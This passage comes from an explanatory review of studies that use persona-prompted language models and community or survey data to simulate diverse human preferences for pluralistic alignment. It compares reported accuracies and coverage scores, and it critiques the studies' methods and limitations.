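The project also includes PERSONA Bench, a benchmark in which a model answers questions for a given persona and a judge model decides whether each answer still needs revision to suit the persona subtly. Models given no information about the persona passed only about 5% of the time, whatever their size. The best method had a model summarize the parts of the profile relevant to the question before answering. The summaries omitted age and lifestyle most often, so the retired manager's age of 73 and love of the outdoors would have been among the details most likely to be left out.

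The paper is inconsistent about whether step-by-step reasoning before answering helps the model. According to the text, it lowers performance, often by a lot, but according to a caption, it improves performance. When each model had up to 16 attempts at a question, Llama 3 70B beat every OpenAI model tested, and GPT-4o was among the worst.

In a separate analysis, the researchers gave personas three attributes, added a fourth, and measured how much the simulated choices changed. No single attribute dominated. This is mildly reassuring, since a simulation driven entirely by race or party would be a caricature, but it doesn't show whether each attribute affects choices as it does in real life.

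Castricato and colleagues concede that the feedback may not match real preferences, that kappa measures consistency and may not capture whether an answer suits someone, and that synthetic personas can perpetuate stereotypes. They also suspect that models play marginalized groups less well. All the personas are American, and they suggest that GPT-4 may play Americans well because its training data contains so much data from Americans. If so, even the agreement between impersonators might be lower for personas from elsewhere.

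### Persona-prompted ratings against human ones

Other researchers have since compared the answers of persona-prompted models with people's own. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, used five datasets in which people of known backgrounds had rated texts. They told four open models to adopt a rater's demographic profile, give a brief reason and rate the text. The table compares the best model's average error in predicting the human ratings with the error from always guessing the dataset's average rating.

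| What people rated | Scale | Always guessing the average | Llama 3.3 70B with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1–5 | 0.815 | 0.778 |
| Politeness of emails | 1–5 | 0.846 | 0.933 |
| Harm in chatbot conversations | 1–3 | 0.829 | 0.488 |
| Doctors' communication with patients | 1–5 | 0.873 | 1.015 |
| Toxicity of social media comments | 1–5 | 1.045 | 0.927 |

Llama beat the constant guess on three datasets and lost on two. The other three models beat it in only one of 15 attempts. The comparison slightly favors the constant guess, which uses the average of the human ratings, because the models were not given any of those ratings. Still, a persona is supposed to predict how a particular person differs from the average, and most of these models did worse than guessing the average for everyone.

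Llama did best on harm in chatbot conversations, where raters' demographics were least related to their ratings, and worst on doctors' communication, where they were most related. This is what one would expect from a model that judges texts well but imitates people badly, though five datasets are too few to settle it, and the comparison doesn't include the same models without personas. Xu and colleagues found no general gap in accuracy between common and rare demographic groups, with a few exceptions such as people without a high school diploma rating politeness. This is some evidence against the suspicion that models imitate minorities less accurately.

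The researchers then added synthetic ratings to the human data used to train a separate model that predicts how individual people rate. This helped the model predict ratings of offensiveness and harm, where people disagreed a lot, but helped little with politeness and not at all with doctors' communication. Randomly chosen personas tended to help more than those chosen for their diverse views. For personal subjects such as medical care, Xu and colleagues recommend using synthetic ratings sparingly and never as a substitute for human ones.

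### Does a more detailed persona help?

PERSONA uses long profiles on the assumption that more detail makes a simulation more faithful. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) tested a similar idea using 29 real studies in which 2,073 people chose their favorite among several designs, mostly for websites and apps. They gave GPT-4.1 the same images and tasks. In the main version, one prompt described the whole audience and asked for answers from 20 of its members at a time.

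The simulated choices differed significantly from the human ones in 44% of 78 tasks with a detailed description of the audience, and in 46% with no description. The simulation picked the most popular design in 53% of tasks. The newer GPT-5.2 did so in 65%, but this improvement could be due to chance.

Simulating one person per conversation, as PERSONA does, was far worse. The simulated people's choices differed significantly from real people's in 91% of tasks, because the simulated people kept choosing the same design. Entropy, scaled from 0 to 1, averaged 0.86 for real people's choices and 0.28 for simulated people's. Differences between the simulated people's profiles hardly affected what they chose. This is a serious failure for pluralistic alignment, because the point of simulating many people is to capture their disagreements.

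Kuric and colleagues' results concern visual taste, not values. All three authors are affiliated with UXtweak, a company whose platform lets designers run studies with real users. They compared detailed and empty descriptions only in the version that put a whole audience in one prompt. Where a study wasn't aimed at a particular kind of person, they filled in typical figures for the general population, so some of the detail was generic. They have shown that describing an audience added little, but a rich individual profile could still be better than a thin one.

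### Why averages are easier than individuals

Models do much better when asked about a group's average judgment. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. It compared the estimates with answers from people in each group, including an average of more than 50 women and 50 men per comment. For women, one estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's answers.

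That sounds more impressive than it is, because a few people are a poor guide to a large group. The paper writes the expected squared error of an average of k estimates as

$$\text{error} = \mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

where μ is the systematic error, V is how much single estimates vary, and γ is how strongly their errors go together. Randomly chosen women who answer for themselves have no systematic error and independent answers, which leaves V/k. Suppose 70% of women find a comment toxic. One woman's answer is either 0 or 1, so V = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A model that always guesses 50% is wrong by 20 percentage points, but its squared error is only 0.2² = 0.04. It would take six women to beat it (0.21/6 = 0.035). More women would reduce the error further, while asking the model again would leave its mistake where it was.

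The same reasoning explains how a model can be useful even when it fails at playing individuals. An average needs only one number per group, but a simulated population must also reproduce the spread around that average. Amin and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the mixed results of persona prompting. They also cite earlier work in which models described the distribution of opinions better than they reproduced it through role-play. Someone who needs to know how many women would object to an answer may therefore get a better estimate by asking the model for a percentage than by questioning 100 simulated women. The percentage can't replace a juror function, though, because it doesn't show which women object.

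Accuracy also fell for many narrower groups. In a dataset of chatbot conversations, the models' errors grew as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated Black and Latino women. For many of the models, errors didn't grow when the target narrowed from Generation Z to less educated Generation Z men, so narrower groups aren't always harder to predict. Human estimators were better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would differ on. All of these tests concerned toxicity or safety. Amin and colleagues warn against extending the results to politics or cultural values, which many of PERSONA's questions cover, without first checking that they hold there.

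## Does it help to start from what real people wrote, answered or chose?

PERSONA relies on GPT-4 to guess what a person with each invented profile would prefer. Researchers can replace some of this guesswork with evidence from real people: text a community reads and writes, survey answers, or choices between chatbot responses. A language model still has to interpret the evidence, so some guesswork remains.

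### Six models trained on news and Reddit

*Modular Pluralism* trains six copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, each on a different body of text. The texts are left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media posts, mainly from Reddit. Each of these community models comments on the user's question. A larger model such as ChatGPT then answers, using the comments in a way that depends on the form of pluralism wanted.

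For an Overton answer, the larger model summarizes all six comments. For a steerable answer, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and bases its answer on that. For a distributional answer, it reads one comment at a time and gives a probability for each possible answer. The system then averages these distributions:

$$d = w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots + w_k d_k, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k = 1$$

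Here $d_i$ is the larger model's distribution after reading community i's comment, and $w_i$ is that community's share of the population. Suppose three communities make up 30%, 40% and 30% of a country, and their comments lead the larger model to give "yes" a probability of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The combined probability is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.53. Weighting by population keeps a small community from counting too much just because it writes a lot online.

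To test Overton pluralism, the researchers used 3,132 situations, such as taking down the web forum 4chan, each with a list of relevant values. A separate model checked how many of these values appeared in each answer. With Llama 2 13B as the larger model, the community comments raised coverage from 17.1% to 29.4%, but with Llama 2 7B coverage fell from 16.8% to 15.0%. Five human annotators and GPT-4 also compared answers produced with ChatGPT as the larger model. The annotators and GPT-4 both found the community system's answers more pluralistic than those ChatGPT gave when only told to reflect diverse values.

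The steerable gains were smaller on real opinion data. When ChatGPT had to pick the most common answer of a given American group, such as Democrats or college graduates, its accuracy rose from 53.1% to 56.4%.

On cross-national surveys, the method reduced the average distance between ChatGPT's answers and people's from 0.435 to 0.316. Part of this reduction may come from averaging several distributions, which spreads out the probability and can shrink the distance by itself. But the method also reduced the distance for an older OpenAI model without alignment training, from 0.360 to 0.274. In a separate test on American survey questions, it hardly changed that model's entropy, so spreading out the probability is unlikely to explain the whole reduction.

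The gains were largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%), as one would expect when most of the training text is American. With the original Llama 2 13B, the distance from Nigerian answers rose from 0.274 to 0.296. Adding a seventh model trained on descriptions of African culture modestly reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya, by an average of 6.7%. Adding one trained on Asian culture had a similarly modest effect, reducing the distance for Japan and India by 5.2%.

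### How much of the community reaches the user?

The larger model can leave the comments out of its final answer. The researchers checked whether each comment supported at least one sentence of that answer, and on average only 51.2% did. The rate was higher for comments from the social media models than for those from the news models (57.7% against 44.7%), with no significant bias against the left, center or right.

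In the final answers, 33.8% of the sentences had no support in any comment and were added by the larger model. These additions probably do sometimes fill gaps the communities left, as *Modular Pluralism* suggests. But they come from the model whose narrow outlook the communities are supposed to correct, and users can't tell from the answer which sentences it added.

Even a faithful summary would represent only what a community publishes. Journalists write news for an audience, and people who post about politics on Reddit may differ from neighbors who vote the same way. The paper lists three other limitations: representative text may be hard to collect at scale, people who belong to several communities are hard to represent, and a badly chosen set of models could reinforce stereotypes. For example, a churchgoing trade unionist from Lagos belongs to at least three communities, and averaging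 the answers of three models might not produce hers.

The researchers also call for more realistic evaluation, potentially with human participants. Their five annotators judged which answer looked more pluralistic, which doesn't show whether a conservative Reddit user, for example, would recognize their own views in what the right-leaning model wrote.

### Plain prompting does better on health questions

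A later benchmark, *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025), was much less favorable. It contains 13,601 situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions on health topics such as refusing a vaccine. The study tested both the community models and plain prompting, which just tells the larger model to reflect diverse values. The table gives the percentage of relevant values that the final answers covered. The last column comes from a follow-up study that replaced the community models with invented roles.

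| Larger model | No instruction | Plain prompting | Six community models | Six invented roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.7 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 |

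The community models did worse than plain prompting in every row, and worse than no instruction in all but one. They also did badly on steerable questions, but were more competitive on distributional ones, where they sometimes came first.

The coverage measure favors long answers, because a value counts as covered if any sentence expresses it. ChatGPT's answers averaged 5.2 sentences when based on community comments and 11.6 with plain prompting. Human annotators judged the community models more favorably than GPT-4 did, but they didn't clearly prefer them either.

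Much of the loss seems to happen in the summary. Shetty and colleagues found that the six comments together expressed 47.8% of the relevant values, nearly twice as many as the best final answer built from them. (Six comments are also much longer than one summary, so the measure exaggerates this gap.)

The same study replaced the community models with an ordinary Mistral 7B playing health-related roles, which GPT-4o selected for each situation. Comments from six roles covered 44.2% of the values, and comments from ten covered 49.4%. Since the community models are also versions of Mistral 7B, this is a fairly direct comparison of real text with role-play, and the real text added less than four percentage points. The comparison slightly favors the roles, because they were specific to health, while the community models were trained on general political text.

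*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into a system called EthosAgents. For each situation, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generates six contrasting roles, each with a name, a core value, an ethical theory, a right or duty, an emotion and a stake in the matter. One example is the "Public Health Steward", a utilitarian who values collective wellbeing and has a duty to reduce harm to the population. A small Qwen model writes about 180 words from each role's standpoint, and the larger model combines these texts as before.

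EthosAgents covered more values than the community models with all seven larger models. However, Zhong and colleagues did not compare it with plain prompting, whose scores in the earlier VITAL results are higher than those of the invented roles with four of the seven models. The roles' win with Qwen2.5 14B is also uncertain, because the paper reports 42.7% in one table and 25.5% in another for what appears to be the same setup.

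The team also reran the community system on its original benchmark with Llama 2 13B, where it covered 22.2% of values and EthosAgents covered 30.0%. *Modular Pluralism* had reported 29.4% for the community system with the same model on almost the same set of situations. Compared with that score, EthosAgents' lead shrinks from 7.8 percentage points to 0.6.

The original benchmark and part of VITAL come from a collection that *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) describes as machine-generated perspectives that people later reviewed. A high coverage score therefore means that an answer matches a list drafted by a language model, which may or may not resemble what any community thinks. The list consists of values, rights and duties, and EthosAgents prompts each role to mention exactly these, which can raise the score without making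 the roles any more like real people.

Two newer methods improved coverage without personas or community text. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) picks six relevant values from a list of 31, then writes a comment for each while shifting the model's internal activity towards that value. On VITAL it covered 30.7% to 43.8% of values and beat the earlier plain-prompting scores with all seven models. Fu and colleagues trained a single 3-billion-parameter model to list distinct perspectives, and it outscored a version of the community system by 19.1% in relative terms. Their training rewarded the model for matching the same kind of machine-drafted list. Simulating communities may be unnecessary if the goal is just to mention many considerations, but researchers need data from people to find out who holds which view.

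### Turning survey answers into preference pairs

Survey answers come from real people, but they can't directly train a chatbot. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) converted such answers into preference pairs. They used the Integrated Values Survey, which has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries, and kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to behave or what they should value. For the first release, they sampled 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education.

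For each respondent and group of questions, a language model received the person's demographic details and actual answers. It then wrote five everyday dilemmas, each with one piece of advice that fitted those answers and one that went against them. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the preferred advice is not to join. A second step expanded both pieces of advice into full chatbot responses. This procedure should produce 410,000 pairs (2,000 respondents × 41 question groups × 5 dilemmas), but the paper reports roughly 500,000.

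The respondent never saw the dilemma or either answer, so the label is still an inference. It has a better basis than PERSONA's, because the model is given what this person told an interviewer about the subject. When the researchers checked 50 examples by hand, 98% were faithful to the survey answers. They also found occasional errors, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

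The team used these pairs to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. They tested the models on 900 dilemmas covering nine cultural dimensions, such as acceptance of hierarchy. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7 on each dimension. They measured error as the average gap between a model's scores and its country's scores in an earlier study of middle managers. Training reduced the error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India).

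For a comparison with invented personas, Agarwal and colleagues took about 1,300 personas mentioning India from PersonaHub, a large collection of synthetic personas, and put them through the same two writing steps. They trained one model on about 5,000 pairs from each source.

| Training data for India | Error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | – |
| Invented personas, about 5,000 pairs | 1.213 | 7.0% |
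| Survey answers, about 5,000 pairs | 1.069 | 18.1% |
| Survey answers, full set | 0.943 | 27.7% |

This is good evidence that survey answers help, but the gap may exaggerate how much. The researchers found the personas by searching for the text "india", which also occurs in "Indiana", while the survey respondents were a representative sample of Indians. So the two datasets differ in who they describe as well as in whether the opinions are real. A cleaner test would give the model demographic details for the same 100 respondents, with and without their survey answers.

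India is also easier to match than Brazil. The researchers chose Brazil when they tested other base models because its profile is further from the global average, so a model couldn't improve just by becoming more generic. The comparison with invented personas doesn't rule out that kind of improvement.

### Typical of the country, or what people want?

The researchers also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan and showed them pairs of answers without saying which model wrote each one. Participants chose the answer "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. They favored the survey-trained model over the original Llama with an estimated probability of 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil. The Brazilian result was not statistically significant. These figures probably overstate the difference in everyday use, because the researchers picked 36 questions on which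 the two models' automatic scores differed most.

Some participants instead compared the survey-trained model with one trained on Community Alignment, a dataset of real people's choices between chatbot answers. The survey-trained model did better in India (62%) and about equally well in Brazil (52%), despite training on far fewer pairs. So survey answers processed by a language model can convey national values about as well as direct human feedback, at least in this small test.

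Representing a country is different from satisfying the people in it. One Japanese participant wrote that society there emphasizes harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. The study asked which answer better matched participants' own values, but Agarwal and colleagues don't report the results. They argue that the sample was too small to estimate a nation's values from personal ones. That is reasonable, especially as 52 of the 68 Indian participants were under 30, but even a small sample could have shown whether these people liked the answers. The reported results, like those of PERSONA's human study, come from participants judging on behalf of someone else.

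The survey-trained models also differ much less than the countries they represent. On the 1-to-7 scales, the five countries' real profiles differ from one another by 0.494 on average, but the models differ by only 0.089, so they kept about 18% of the variation between countries. A different training method, which imitates the preferred answers and ignores the rejected ones, kept up to 30%, so the training method causes some of the loss. The models' similarity also makes the error reductions less impressive, because if all five moved in roughly the same direction, some of India's improvement may have had little to do with India. Scoring the Japanese model against India's profile would show how much.

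### Inferring a persona from someone's choices

National surveys don't show what an individual chatbot user wants. FSPO, described earlier, adapts to a user based on a few of their own choices. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) use such choices to write a persona, instead of starting with one.

The method has a model look at two answers the user has compared, guess which one they preferred, and explain why. It discards explanations that led to a wrong guess. After ten attempts with different subsets of the user's choices, it keeps the explanations that best predict a few choices held back for checking. The model then writes a persona from those explanations and selects the most informative past choices. A model judge receives the persona and the selected choices when it predicts what the user will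 prefer next.

Ryan and colleagues tested this on real users of PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous chatbots. They kept only comparisons on which several model judges disagreed, so accuracy is low throughout. The table shows the results with Llama 3.3 70B. Guessing would score 50%.

| What the judge had to go on | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
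| The user's demographics | – | 53.9% |
| Inferred persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Inferred persona and past choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |

Only the past choices improved accuracy here. Adding a persona to them didn't help, and a persona alone was no better than having no information about the person. Personas were more useful to the smaller Llama 3.1 8B when it used persona-writing instructions developed with the larger model. Its accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 53.7% to 59.2% with a persona alone, and to 61.6% with a persona and past choices.

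The personas may be too generic. PRISM's participants had described in their own words what they wanted from a chatbot, so the researchers could compare the personas with those descriptions. GPT-4o mini judged that the larger model's personas strongly matched their own user's description 56% of the time, but also matched a randomly chosen user's 46% to 47% of the time.

An ordinary reward model trained on many users' pooled choices, with no personalization, beat every prompted judge, reaching 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM. Adding personas to its training raised these figures to 72.2% and 64.0%, but the gains were well within the margin of error. The reward model needed thousands of human comparisons from the same platforms, and developers who turn to simulated feedback usually lack such data.
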